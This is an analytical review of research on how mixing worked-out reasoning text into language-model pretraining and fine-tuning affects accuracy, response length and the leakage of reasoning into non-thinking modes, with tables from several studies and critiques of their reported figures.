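In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can think aloud during a task without changing how well they do it, although they may take longer. They also argued that asking people to explain or justify what they do can affect how well they do it, because it makes them produce thoughts they might not otherwise have had. In 2011, Ericsson, Mark Fox and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies that supported both claims. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on accuracy, while explaining improved it.

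Chi and colleagues invited students to explain every line, so the procedure itself may have helped the students who gave explanations.

Even when talking through a problem doesn't change how well people solve it, what they say may leave out some of what produced the answer. Atkinson and colleagues describe a theory in which learners first imitate examples, then follow rules they can put into words, and later solve familiar problems without going through those rules. By then, an accurate report of their thoughts would not include the rules, because they no longer think about them.

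### Which predictions carry over to models

The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* describes a typical human experiment, in which one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems, and the other only solves problems. This differs from comparing worked-out text with answer-only text, because students who solve a problem have to find the steps themselves, while a model trained on answer-only text gets the answer without having to produce any steps. Problem solving is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts. The effect of 0.48 therefore doesn't estimate how much a model would gain if developers replaced answer-only text with worked-out text.

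Cognitive load theory's explanation of why worked examples help students also doesn't apply to language models. A student who is searching for a solution has less attention left for learning its structure, but next-token training involves no search. Written steps can serve as working memory when a model answers a question, but cognitive load theory is about what happens during learning.

Without that explanation, there is less reason to expect a full expertise reversal in models, in which worked examples do harm. A weaker version, in which they stop helping much, is plausible. If a model already gives each token of a solution a probability of 0.99, the loss per token is only about 0.01, and training on the solution changes little. The solution still takes up tokens that other text could have used. The most useful share of worked-out text may therefore depend on what the model already knows,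 and differ between weaker and stronger models.

The limited transfer in the algebra experiments suggests that a model trained on many solutions to one type of problem might do well on new problems of that type but poorly on problems with a slightly different structure. Testing only the familiar type could then overstate what the model had learned. This prediction doesn't depend on working memory, and researchers can check it by changing the structure of the test problems.

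The human studies mostly measured accuracy, and sometimes time or errors, but not how much students wrote, so they can't be used to predict how often a model will write steps. The students in the algebra experiments who finished in half the time may well have written less. Students can learn a method from a solution without copying the way it is set out, whereas next-token training teaches a model to copy the form too. The same worked examples could therefore lead models to write more steps and people to write fewer.

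People can learn to solve problems without writing out the steps, but they need practice as well as examples. According to Atkinson and colleagues, examples are most useful at the beginning, and practice in solving problems is critical for fast, automatic performance. By analogy, a model that sees only worked-out text might go on needing the steps. Researchers have tried a version of fading on models by gradually removing the steps during training. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so some problems will still require written steps however much it practices.

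The think-aloud studies are also weak grounds for trusting a model's chain of thought. They found that people who talked while they worked were about as accurate as people who worked in silence. For a model, writing steps is often part of solving the problem, and the human results don't establish whether its answer depends on the steps it writes.

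## How much reasoning text to put in pretraining

A pretraining run has a limited number of tokens, so each worked solution replaces other text. Worked solutions show a model how to combine facts, but they are long, and even a large collection may leave out many facts the model will need. Huang and colleagues studied this trade-off first in small artificial worlds, where they controlled every fact, and then on mathematical text.

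### Single facts and chains of facts

One of these worlds has 32 people and 32 relations, such as "assessor" and "trainer", which makes 1,024 facts. One fact might be that Nevaeh's assessor is Jesse, and another that Jesse's trainer is Delaney. An atomic document contains a single fact. A reasoning example contains a question, such as who the trainer of Nevaeh's assessor is, and a solution that gives both facts before the answer, Delaney.

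Huang and colleagues included every fact in the atomic documents but kept a fraction q of the facts out of the reasoning examples. They then tested the models on chains that included at least one of these held-out facts. To answer correctly, a model had to reason through a chain using a fact it had seen only on its own.

They trained small transformers from scratch on chains of two, three or four steps and varied the fraction of atomic documents. In every setting, some mixture produced more correct final answers than either kind of document alone. Four-step chains worked best with a larger fraction of atomic documents than shorter chains did. Holding out more facts lowered the best accuracy, and the range of good mixtures generally narrowed or moved towards fewer atomic documents.

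State tracking is a more abstract version of the same task. The model receives a starting entity and a list of L relations, and must name the entity reached after each one. Reasoning traces and atomic examples have the same prompt, but a trace trains the model on every entity in the chain, while an atomic example trains it only on the first. In a world of 64 entities and 8 relations, a one-layer transformer again did best with a mixture of the two. The best proportion of atomic examples generally rose with L and fell with q, except in chains of three and four steps with 30% of facts held out, where several mixtures did about equally well.

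In the training data, the steps followed every question about a chain. The data contained no answer-only version of the reasoning example, which would ask the two-step question and reply "Delaney". One-step facts such as "Nevaeh's assessor is Jesse" don't count as answer-only text. A model that matched its data would therefore write the steps every time, whether atomic documents made up 10% of the mixture or 90%. The same is true of state tracking, because atomic examples and traces both begin with the entity reached by the first relation. So these experiments provide no evidence about how often a model would write out a chain if it could skip the steps.

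### A formula for the best mixture

Huang and colleagues also worked out the best mixture mathematically for a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Let b be the weight of atomic examples in the loss, so that reasoning traces have weight 1 − b. The value of b that gives the lowest error on held-out facts at later steps of a chain is approximately

b(z) = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

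For chains of two steps with half the facts held out, z is 1 and b is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. For chains of four steps, z is 2 and b is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If three quarters of the facts are missing from the four-step traces, z is again 1 and b is 0.50.

It may seem odd that longer chains call for more single facts. The proof explains why. Early in training, the fall in error is proportional to

b × (1 − b) × [b + (1 − b)/z]

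The factor b appears because only atomic examples teach the held-out facts, and 1 − b appears because only traces train the later steps. The bracket represents how well the model knows the facts that appear in traces, which it needs to learn how a later step uses a fact. Atomic examples contribute b to this knowledge and traces contribute (1 − b)/z.

The traces contribute less as chains get longer because, at first, the model learns facts only from the first step of a trace. In a trace with L steps, that step accounts for 1/L of the loss, so the model learns half as much about the first fact from a four-step trace as from a two-step one. With longer chains, it therefore depends more on atomic examples for its facts. Covering more facts with the same number of traces has a similar effect, because each fact appears in fewer of them. Huang and colleagues argue more simply that a longer trace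 uses more of the training budget and leaves less for learning facts.

b stays between 1/3 and 2/3 however long the chains are, so the formula always gives substantial weight to both kinds of example. The formula's exact values probably don't carry over to real models. The proof fixes the training time and lets the number of facts grow, so it describes a model that has only begun to learn. It also assumes that every fact is equally common and that exactly one relation leads from any entity to any other. The results from the ordinary one-layer transformer support the direction of the two trends, with the exceptions mentioned above.

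### From 0% to 100% reasoning data

For a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text. They mixed FineMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics, with part of MathLake, a set of problems with worked solutions. They raised MathLake's share of the tokens from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and measured the loss on written solutions to GSM8K problems. These are some of the results, with the approximate number of passes over the 277 million tokens of MathLake data:

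| MathLake's share of tokens | Passes over MathLake | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7 | 1.608 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 90% | 32 | 2.402 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

Loss was lowest with 20% reasoning text, though 10% was almost as good. The model trained on the 20% mix gave the tokens of a solution a geometric mean probability of about 20%, compared with 17% for the model trained only on FineMath. At 50%, nearly all of the benefit was gone.

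Repetition, which grows with the share of reasoning text, is probably one reason, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Going from 90% to 100% added only about four passes, yet the loss tripled. Without web text, the model's training loss fell to 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising, which suggests it was memorizing the solutions. Including 10% other text prevented most of the damage.

The 0% model was also trained on some worked-out text, because FineMath consists of web pages that teach mathematics, and many of them must include worked solutions. The sweep therefore identifies the best amount of one dataset to add to a mixture that already contains similar material. The total share of worked-out text in the best mixture was higher than 20%, by an unknown amount.

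The loss on a written solution combines how likely the model is to write out steps with how accurately it predicts them. It doesn't measure how often the model would reach the right answer.

Huang and colleagues then varied the reasoning data at shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. They made only a quarter, half or three quarters of MathLake available, and separately compared its easier and harder halves, using equal numbers of tokens. Harder problems had longer solutions, averaging 680 tokens at difficulty level 9 and 258 at level 1. The best mixture depended on both how much of MathLake was available and how hard its problems were, which they consider consistent with their formula. The comparison is loose, however, because FineMath isn't a collection of single facts, and a model that takes the same number of tokens from a quarter of the solutions sees each one four times as often.

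### Why the best share depends on the length of the run

A 20% share can't be a general rule, because longer runs would have to repeat the same data more times to fill it. A trillion-token run would have to repeat the MathLake data more than 700 times.

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, measured how the best share of specialized data changes with the length of pretraining. They mixed specialized datasets of about 300 million tokens into the pretraining data of models with a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the same specialized data. For a dataset of music in written notation, a share of 10% of tokens gave the lowest loss in pretraining runs of less than 30 billion tokens. In longer runs, 5% was better, and beyond about 240 billion tokens the best share was 2%. At every length, the right share of specialized data was better than none.

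The datasets also included mathematical proofs, which are closer to worked-out reasoning than music is. After fine-tuning, models whose pretraining data was 2% proofs were up to six percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of a mathematics test than models given proofs only in fine-tuning.

Baek and colleagues suggest that mixing in other text helps prevent memorization. A model can see specialized text dozens of times without much harm when it makes up only a small part of each batch, but fine-tuning on specialized text alone leads to overfitting after about five passes. This fits the jump between 90% and 100% in the MathLake experiment, although 10% of other text is far less than Baek and colleagues used.

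### Early or late

A developer must also decide when to introduce reasoning data. Huang and colleagues tested this with runs of 10,000 steps in which MathLake always made up 20% of all tokens, but in which the model trained only on FineMath for an initial period. With no delay, the loss on GSM8K solutions was 1.744. It rose to 1.771 with a delay of 4,000 steps, 1.853 with 6,000 and 2.411 with 8,000. (The same overall share produced a loss of 1.608 in the earlier sweep, so losses are comparable only within each experiment.)

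The researchers recommend including reasoning data from the start, but their experiment only weakly supports this because starting later also made the data more concentrated. To fit the same amount of MathLake into fewer steps, they had to raise its share after the delay to 33% for a 4,000-step delay and to 100% for an 8,000-step delay. The sweep had already shown that very high shares do harm. Delays that kept the share at or below a third increased the loss by less than 0.03.

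Very small datasets can work better when they are added late in pretraining. In one of Baek and colleagues' experiments, adding 30 million tokens of music data only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than spreading them over all 200 billion, because the longer schedule repeated the data too many times. With just 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even when the data came late. The advantage of starting early therefore depends on having enough text to avoid excessive repetition.

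### Twenty per cent of a trillion tokens

Akter and colleagues tested reasoning data on a much larger scale, pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only general text, which included mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data replaced 20% of the tokens. One of these used a large, diverse dataset with answers averaging about 550 tokens, another used a small, high-quality dataset with answers of more than 10,000 tokens, and the third used both.

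They then fine-tuned all four models on the small, high-quality dataset. These are the average scores from the paper's tables:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| None, with twice as much fine-tuning | – | 34.01 |
| Small, high-quality | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large, diverse | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both | 64.07 | 50.95 |

Scores are lower after fine-tuning because the researchers switched to harder tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. Before fine-tuning, most of the benefit was in mathematics. The model with large, diverse data averaged 75.56 on two mathematics tests, compared with 47.17 for the model without reasoning data. On tests of common sense and reading, the two models' scores differed by less than a point.

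Adding the high-quality data to the diverse data did not change the average score before fine-tuning, but raised it by 4.25 points afterward. On its own, the high-quality dataset helped much less than the diverse one. Akter and colleagues attribute this to its smaller size and narrower range, but repetition may have contributed. At roughly 12 billion tokens, the dataset would have needed up to 17 passes to fill its share. The average answer was also longer than the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once during pretraining, so the model often had to predict the later steps without seeing the question.

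### Trying to catch up

Akter and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning of a model pretrained without reasoning data to test whether it could catch up. Its average score rose from 29.92 to 34.01, still 3.32 points below the weakest model that had seen reasoning data in pretraining. The paper's text gives the improvement as 7.39 points, but it starts from 26.62, which appears to be the baseline's average over several fine-tuning datasets. The correct improvement is 4.09 points, which is the figure in their online summary.

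The gap also varied by subject. The model with twice the fine-tuning scored slightly higher in science than the model pretrained on high-quality reasoning data (40.69 against 40.00), but much lower in code (14.60 against 24.76).

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't replace reasoning data in pretraining. Their experiment shows only that doubling the fine-tuning doesn't make up for leaving that data out. They fine-tuned each model on 4.8 million samples, which would be about 50 billion tokens at the average length of the high-quality answers. Doubling this gave the model pretrained without reasoning data roughly another 50 billion, while the models it was compared with had seen 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. Four or five times as much fine-tuning might have been enough to catch up.

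The kind of fine-tuning data mattered more than the amount. The three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 44.99 after fine-tuning on the long, high-quality answers and 31.54 after fine-tuning on the shorter, diverse ones. Doubling the diverse data barely changed the average and lowered the mathematics score by 4.92 points. Keeping only the diverse answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the dataset, raised the average from 32.84 to 42.66. But models fine-tuned on longer reasoning were worse at following instructions.

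*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a mathematical analysis, reaches a similar conclusion about pretraining and fine-tuning. In its model of training, diverse and balanced pretraining data builds abilities that become visible only later. Fine-tuning works best with a few difficult examples, and too many can weaken what the model learned in pretraining.

### After reinforcement learning

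Akter and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to two of the fine-tuned models, one pretrained without reasoning data and one pretrained with both datasets. Across eight tests, the model without reasoning data in pretraining averaged 37.92 and the other averaged 56.66. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, they scored 12.29 and 45.21, respectively.

In the researchers' tables, the gap shrank slightly after reinforcement learning, from 20.8 points to 18.7, although they describe it as continuing to widen. The earlier figure comes from the scores on the same eight tests before reinforcement learning, which average 36.1 and 56.9. Most of the earlier difference therefore remained after reinforcement learning, at least in a run that went through its training problems only once.

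Some of that difference may come from failures to finish or to answer in the required form. After fine-tuning, the model without reasoning data in pretraining scored 15.91 on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, and the model pretrained on the small dataset scored 8.46. Guessing would give about 25, so a model that always chose an option would be unlikely to score this low. The fine-tuning answers were very long, so the models may have learned to write at length without reaching a conclusion, but Akter and colleagues report neither the length of the responses nor how many were incomplete.

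The experiment also has no answer-only version of the reasoning data. The 200 billion tokens contained questions and answers about mathematics, science and code as well as written steps, and any of these could have raised the scores. A fifth model, pretrained on the same questions with only the final answers, would help separate the effect of the steps from the effects of the subject matter and format.

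### Pretraining without any written reasoning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. The records list moves without any analysis, so pretraining included no written reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles, which have a single best move at each turn.

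The researchers compared two kinds of fine-tuning data, each covering the same number of chess puzzles. One contained only the solution moves. The other put a reasoning trace before the solution, written only in chess moves, that showed several ways the game might continue. To write the traces, the researchers sampled continuations from a pretrained model and arranged them as a search through a tree of moves.

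This fine-tuning experiment comes closer to comparing answer-only text with worked-out text than the pretraining experiments do, though the examples with traces were longer. At every model size, fine-tuning on solutions alone increased the fraction of puzzles solved in one attempt. For larger models, fine-tuning with traces was better when the model had 16 attempts and needed only one success, especially on harder puzzles. The traces helped these models find a wider range of correct solutions. Shen and colleagues included traces in either all the examples or none, so they didn't test the shares in between.

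The models fine-tuned on traces then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model only if every move was correct. The better a model had been at predicting human games, the more puzzles it solved afterwards. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and later performance was 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. As training went on, the traces included better moves and more alternatives at each point, but did not extend further ahead. The models still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

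These results suggest that a model can learn the form of written reasoning after pretraining, but that the quality of what it writes depends heavily on what it learned during pretraining. The form is unusually easy to learn in chess, because each line in a trace looks like part of a game. A language model that had never seen a worked solution would have more to learn in fine-tuning.

Shen and colleagues found a similar relationship in a language model with a billion parameters. They took 14 versions of it that had been pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining again led to better results and faster improvement. In both experiments, the researchers varied the amount of pretraining, not the share of reasoning in it. Part of the benefit that Akter and colleagues found could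 therefore come from extra practice at predicting mathematics, which their reasoning data also gave the models.

### Whether early learning lasts longer

Including reasoning data in pretraining might also make later training less likely to erase what the model learned from it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested this kind of forgetting with music and instruction data. They pretrained models on web text, trained them further on a target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the target dataset into pretraining.

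When the second stage continued until the loss stopped falling, models with and without early exposure to music data predicted music almost equally well. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music. Models that perform similarly after one training stage can therefore differ after the next.

Feng and colleagues then fixed the total amount of music data, so any they added to pretraining was taken from the second stage. Keeping all of it for the second stage gave the best immediate results, but moving some to pretraining gave the best results after the chemistry fine-tuning. According to *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a few per cent of the pretraining mixture is enough to help a model resist forgetting in this way.

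The explanation comes from an analysis of a two-layer linear network. If the network learns nothing in pretraining about features that only the target data uses, those features stay at zero in the second stage. The network can then fit the target data only by changing features that it also uses for other tasks, and later fine-tuning overwrites these changes. If pretraining includes some target data, the network learns the specialized features then, and later fine-tuning on other data doesn't change them. A small share of target data is enough if the features are strong, because a feature of strength s has an effective strength of a × s when the target data makes up a share a of the mixture, and the network learns the feature if this product passes a threshold.

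The common practice of replaying old data during later training may not fully substitute for including specialized data in pretraining. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned models on music with 10% or 20% general text mixed in. This slowed overfitting, but models whose pretraining included music still predicted it better.

If writing out steps behaves like these other skills, a model that learned to do so in pretraining would be more likely to keep doing it after fine-tuning, which would matter to anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning. But none of these researchers counted how often a model wrote out steps before and after fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues measured only loss. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which can change the form of a model's responses much more directly than fine-tuning on chemistry does.

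### What open models use

Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and chat data out of the main stage of pretraining for Olmo 3, an open model. They argue that there is too little of this data to have much effect among trillions of tokens, and that it raises test scores so much that it becomes hard to judge the effect of other data. Web pages made up 76.1% of the tokens at this stage, academic documents 13.6% and code 6.9%. FineMath, mathematical web text of the kind used in the MathLake experiment, made up 2.6%.

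Olmo 3 was trained on thinking traces only in mid-training. They made up roughly 0.14% of all tokens in pretraining and mid-training combined, compared with the 20% that Akter and colleagues used. FineMath supplied about 152 billion tokens, about 18 times as many as the thinking traces. Much of the worked-out text in Olmo 3's training data may therefore have come from ordinary web pages rather than from what its developers called reasoning data.

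NVIDIA, where most of Akter and colleagues worked, includes such data earlier in training. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), that model's pretraining mixture had "SFT-style" data in three categories: general, science and mathematics, and code. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on its successor, cites the results of Akter and colleagues as the reason for adding reasoning-focused datasets to pretraining.

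*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the same reason for including SFT-style data. It describes a 550-billion-parameter model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The rest was SFT-style data, code, mathematics, academic text, other languages and several smaller categories.

Even an exact figure for SFT-style data would not give the share of worked-out text, because answers in a question-and-answer format don't always include steps. Among the new datasets for Ultra, one has short factual questions, which have no steps to show. Another has multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with a chain of thought added. A third has questions modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks, with reasoning or background knowledge added only where the developers thought it appropriate. In a trial on an earlier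 model, adding benchmark-style questions like these raised the GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9, but the mathematics average only from 87.6 to 87.9.

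## How the mixture sets when, and in what form, a model writes its steps

Most pretraining experiments measured accuracy or loss, not what the models wrote. Fine-tuning experiments come closer to measuring a model's tendency to reason in writing, because several report response length for each mixture. Length is only a rough guide, since a 300-token response may contain a short worked solution or a wordy answer with no steps. An 8,000-token response, though, almost certainly contains a long chain of thought.

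### From short responses to full reasoning

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, varied the share directly. They collected responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long trace followed by a condensed final response, and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not write such traces on its own. Some training examples included the trace, and the others kept only the final response. The researchers chose at random which examples kept the trace, and set their share at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100%. In another run, they kept the trace only for harder questions, those where DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with a model that doesn't reason at length. This left traces in 36% of the examples.

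Each training question ended with an instruction, either to think carefully or to answer directly, and a number of words to aim for. The researchers tested the models on GPQA, the set of multiple-choice science questions, with each instruction. In a third condition they also supplied the token that opens a reasoning trace, so that the model had to continue one. The table gives the average length in tokens and the accuracy:

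| Examples with full reasoning | "Answer directly" | "Think carefully" | "Think carefully", trace already opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 321 (34.0%) | 541 (32.4%) | – |
| 20% | 511 (31.2%) | 1,056 (31.8%) | 8,642 (34.7%) |
| 36%, harder questions | 799 (34.5%) | 2,033 (35.1%) | 7,562 (38.9%) |
| 40% | 847 (31.8%) | 1,643 (33.2%) | 9,155 (36.7%) |
| 60% | 730 (34.1%) | 1,683 (35.3%) | 7,140 (37.5%) |
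| 100% | 5,134 (36.3%) | 7,817 (37.3%) | 8,741 (37.6%) |

When models were instructed to answer directly, raising the share of worked-out reasoning from 0% to 60% roughly doubled the length of their responses, and raising it from 60% to 100% multiplied the length by seven. The instruction had a limited effect on the model trained only on full traces, which had no short responses to imitate.

The middle column is harder to explain. In training, the instruction to think carefully always came with a full trace, so a model that matched its data in each context would write a trace nearly every time it saw that instruction. The mixed models' responses were much too short for that. If each response was about as long as the average in one or the other of the two outer columns, the models wrote traces about 7% of the time at a share of 20%, 10% at 40% and 15% at 60%. Li and colleagues do not report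 how often the models opened a trace, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that the opening token was a far stronger cue than the instruction. The test instruction also left out the number of words, which may have made it a weaker cue still.

Choosing the harder questions for full reasoning gave the highest accuracy, 38.9%, with about a third of the traces. The model trained on all the traces scored 37.6%. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.6 or 0.7 points, so chance could explain the difference.

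The maximum length of the training examples mattered as well as the share of full traces. Li and colleagues halved that maximum to 8,192 tokens for a model still trained only on full traces. When asked to think carefully, the model wrote an average of 440 tokens, down from 7,817, and its accuracy fell from 37.3% to 32.5%.

The condensed responses contain more than final answers. The model trained only on them wrote 321 tokens in reply to a multiple-choice question, which is enough for a brief explanation. The experiment therefore mostly compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

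### Long chains, short chains and unwanted monologue

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, made that comparison deliberately. They took 1,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and had another model rewrite them in a shorter form that kept the logical structure and the key steps. The rewriting worked for 984 of them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the long traces, the short ones, or both together, which made the mixture almost exactly half and half by documents. Here are the accuracy and the average length in characters:

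| Fine-tuning data | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | 92.4% (12,351) | 53.3% (53,456) | 59.1% (56,041) |
| Short only | 82.6% (3,206) | 16.7% (6,646) | 49.0% (3,962) |
| Both | 94.6% (8,649) | 60.0% (40,251) | 61.1% (21,996) |

The mixed model wrote less than the model trained on long traces and was slightly more accurate. The gain on AIME24 was two problems out of 30, so the evidence for the reduction in length is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

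The mixture only partly explains that reduction. In training, the prompt included an instruction to think in detail before a long trace and briefly before a short one. The tests above instead used an instruction to think an "appropriate" amount, which had not appeared in the mixed model's training. When the researchers asked the mixed model for detailed thinking, its responses to AIME24 averaged 53,107 characters, almost as many as the long-only model's. When they asked for brief thinking, the average was 4,490. So on AIME24, the mixture made a range of lengths possible, and the prompt determined the length within that range. On GPQA, the mixture itself had some effect, since even the detailed responses were about a quarter shorter than the long-only model's.

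Yu and colleagues also tried letting the rewriting model compress the traces freely. The share of short examples stayed the same, but the fine-tuned model wrote only 5,876 characters per AIME24 problem and solved 33.3% of the problems. Counting documents would not distinguish the two mixtures, although one led to responses about seven times as long as the other. On a smaller model, Yu and colleagues varied the number of short chains per long one from zero to one. They expect the best ratio to differ between models and tasks.

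A developer who wants a conversational model may not want long chains of reasoning. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models from Mistral, with an "instruct" version for general use and a separate reasoning version. The developers tried adding varying proportions of long reasoning traces to the instruct version's fine-tuning data. Higher proportions improved its results on science and mathematics tests, but also led to excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking. The developers judged this unnatural for a general-purpose chat model, even though they had paired the traces with special system prompts that could have kept the reasoning style separate from the chat style.

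Liu and colleagues did not publish the proportions or the scores, so readers cannot tell from their report at what share the monologue appeared. Their one example is a competition problem about number bases, in which the model writes "Wait" and rechecks its work by a second method. The example shows the style, but not how often it appeared in ordinary conversation.

The developers trained the reasoning version on both short and long examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture made the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, produce rambling, repetitive and sometimes endless responses. They reduced the problem by training the model to match a larger reasoning model's probabilities for every possible next token. A mixture that suits a larger model may therefore cause a small one to ramble or fail to stop.

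### One model with two modes

Mistral dealt with the conflict by releasing separate models. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines both behaviours in one model, and a setting in the prompt selects between them. Its responses have a marked space for reasoning, which contains a long trace in thinking examples and is empty in non-thinking examples, where a short solution follows it. Qwen3's developers call training on both kinds of data "thinking mode fusion".

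According to Wang and colleagues, Qwen3's developers trained the model to reason at length before fine-tuning it on a mixture of long reasoning and short responses. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (*Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, 2026) describe a different order, with the short responses first.

A model can still reason in its answer when its reasoning space is left empty. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. On AIME24, Qwen3's responses averaged 4,062 tokens and the older model's averaged 1,729. The gap was smaller on MATH500, at 958 tokens against 703, but Qwen3's responses there used "wait", "hmm" and similar words 646 times in total, while the older model's never did.

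The fine-tuning mixture may not be the only cause. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen3 also went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks before its general reinforcement learning, and they think this probably explains why its responses differ in length from those of their own instruct models.

Wang and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, which classed between 92% and 100% of Qwen3's non-thinking responses as containing reasoning outside the marked space. This figure overstates the leak, because the judge counted any chain of thought in the visible response, including an ordinary worked solution. In the example they print, the prompt itself asks the model to reason step by step. The counts of "wait" and "hmm" are better evidence that the style of the long traces had spread.

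### What reduces the leak

To see how the training data affects the leak, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with different numbers of thinking and no-think examples. In one set of runs they fixed the total at 80,000 and varied the ratio. In another they kept about five thinking examples to every four no-think ones and varied the total. The two sets make more sense together, in order of the number of no-think examples (the counts are rounded and the share is in documents):

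| No-think examples | Thinking examples | Thinking share | No-think length on MATH500 (tokens) | Thinking accuracy on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 11,000 | 56% | 2,214 | 18.3% |
| 18,000 | 22,000 | 56% | 1,438 | 19.3% |
| 27,000 | 53,000 | 67% | 1,121 | 31.3% |
| 36,000 | 44,000 | 56% | 1,086 | 27.7% |
| 53,000 | 27,000 | 33% | 761 | 25.0% |
| 62,000 | 78,000 | 56% | 776 | 36.0% |
| 64,000 | 16,000 | 20% | 789 | 20.6% |

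Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset and a moderately higher proportion of no-think data both reduce the leak. The combined table suggests more simply that the leak depends mainly on the number of no-think examples in the training data. The last two runs had almost the same number of no-think examples and produced no-think responses of almost the same length, although one had nearly five times as many thinking examples. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar pattern on MATH500, where its no-think responses shortened from about 1,100 tokens to about 800.

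Accuracy in thinking mode likewise depended mostly on the number of thinking examples. On AIME24, it was 18% to 21% in the three runs with the fewest and 36% in the run with the most. With a fixed total, every no-think example replaces a thinking one. When the thinking share fell from 67% to 20%, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 86.6% to 83.1%, while the number of correct answers on the harder AIME24 problems fell by a third. The researchers describe thinking accuracy as largely unaffected by the ratio, which is roughly true on MATH500 but not on AIME24.

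These shares would be very different if measured in tokens. In the run with a thinking share of 20%, thinking responses to MATH500 averaged 4,843 tokens and no-think responses averaged 789. If the training examples had similar lengths, thinking examples made up about 60% of the training tokens.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which already had thinking and non-thinking modes, on 1,500 long solutions to difficult problems and between 375 and 6,000 short solutions to GSM8K problems. Because the number of long solutions stayed fixed, any change in thinking mode had to come from the short ones. As the number of short solutions rose from 375 to 6,000, non-thinking responses became about 28% shorter and thinking responses about 19% shorter. Accuracy fell from 22.4% to 19.9% in thinking mode and rose from 68.5% to 70.1% in non-thinking mode.

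So habits from each mode can carry over to the other, though the training runs with more short solutions were also longer. The changes in accuracy are small, since 2.5 points is about nine of the 375 test questions. Training on the long solutions last instead of first made non-thinking responses only about 5% longer on average.

The order of training mattered more in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Training the Qwen model on thinking examples alone before the mixture shortened its no-think responses from 2,214 tokens to 870 with 20,000 examples, and from 776 to 586 with 140,000. They suggest that long traces dominate early learning in a mixed run and interfere with learning the short format, but they haven't tested this explanation. For Llama, the order made little difference on MATH500.

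The researchers also compared datasets in which every question had both a thinking and a no-think response with datasets in which the two kinds of response came from different questions. With 40,000 examples, using different questions shortened the Qwen model's no-think responses from 1,438 tokens to 943. It again had little effect on Llama.

When less reasoning leaked into no-think responses, accuracy often fell. With 20,000 examples, training on thinking examples first lowered no-think accuracy on MATH500 from 60.1% to 47.3%. Wang and colleagues' recommended recipe, which combines this order with 140,000 examples, kept MATH500 accuracy at about 63% while nearly halving response length. But on a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, it cut no-think responses from 2,014 tokens to 957, and accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 60.6%. The leaked reasoning had probably produced many of the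 correct answers. A user who switches such a model to non-thinking mode may therefore get good answers because the model still writes out some of its reasoning.

How much reasoning leaks into no-think mode also depends on the subject. All the training problems were mathematical, and after 140,000 examples the Qwen model still averaged 4,583 tokens in no-think mode on GPQA's science questions, compared with 977 before fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to keep these answers short in mathematics but not in science.

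In the earlier comparison with a model trained only on no-think responses, the mixed model seemed hardly to leak on AIME24. That result now looks less secure, because Wang and colleagues report exactly the same length and accuracy, 853.82 tokens and 5%, for a different model, trained with their recommended recipe. One of the two entries may be a copying error. In the seven runs in the table above, no-think responses to AIME24 averaged between 1,293 and 5,654 tokens, so the leak probably extends to harder problems.

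### Three formats before reinforcement learning

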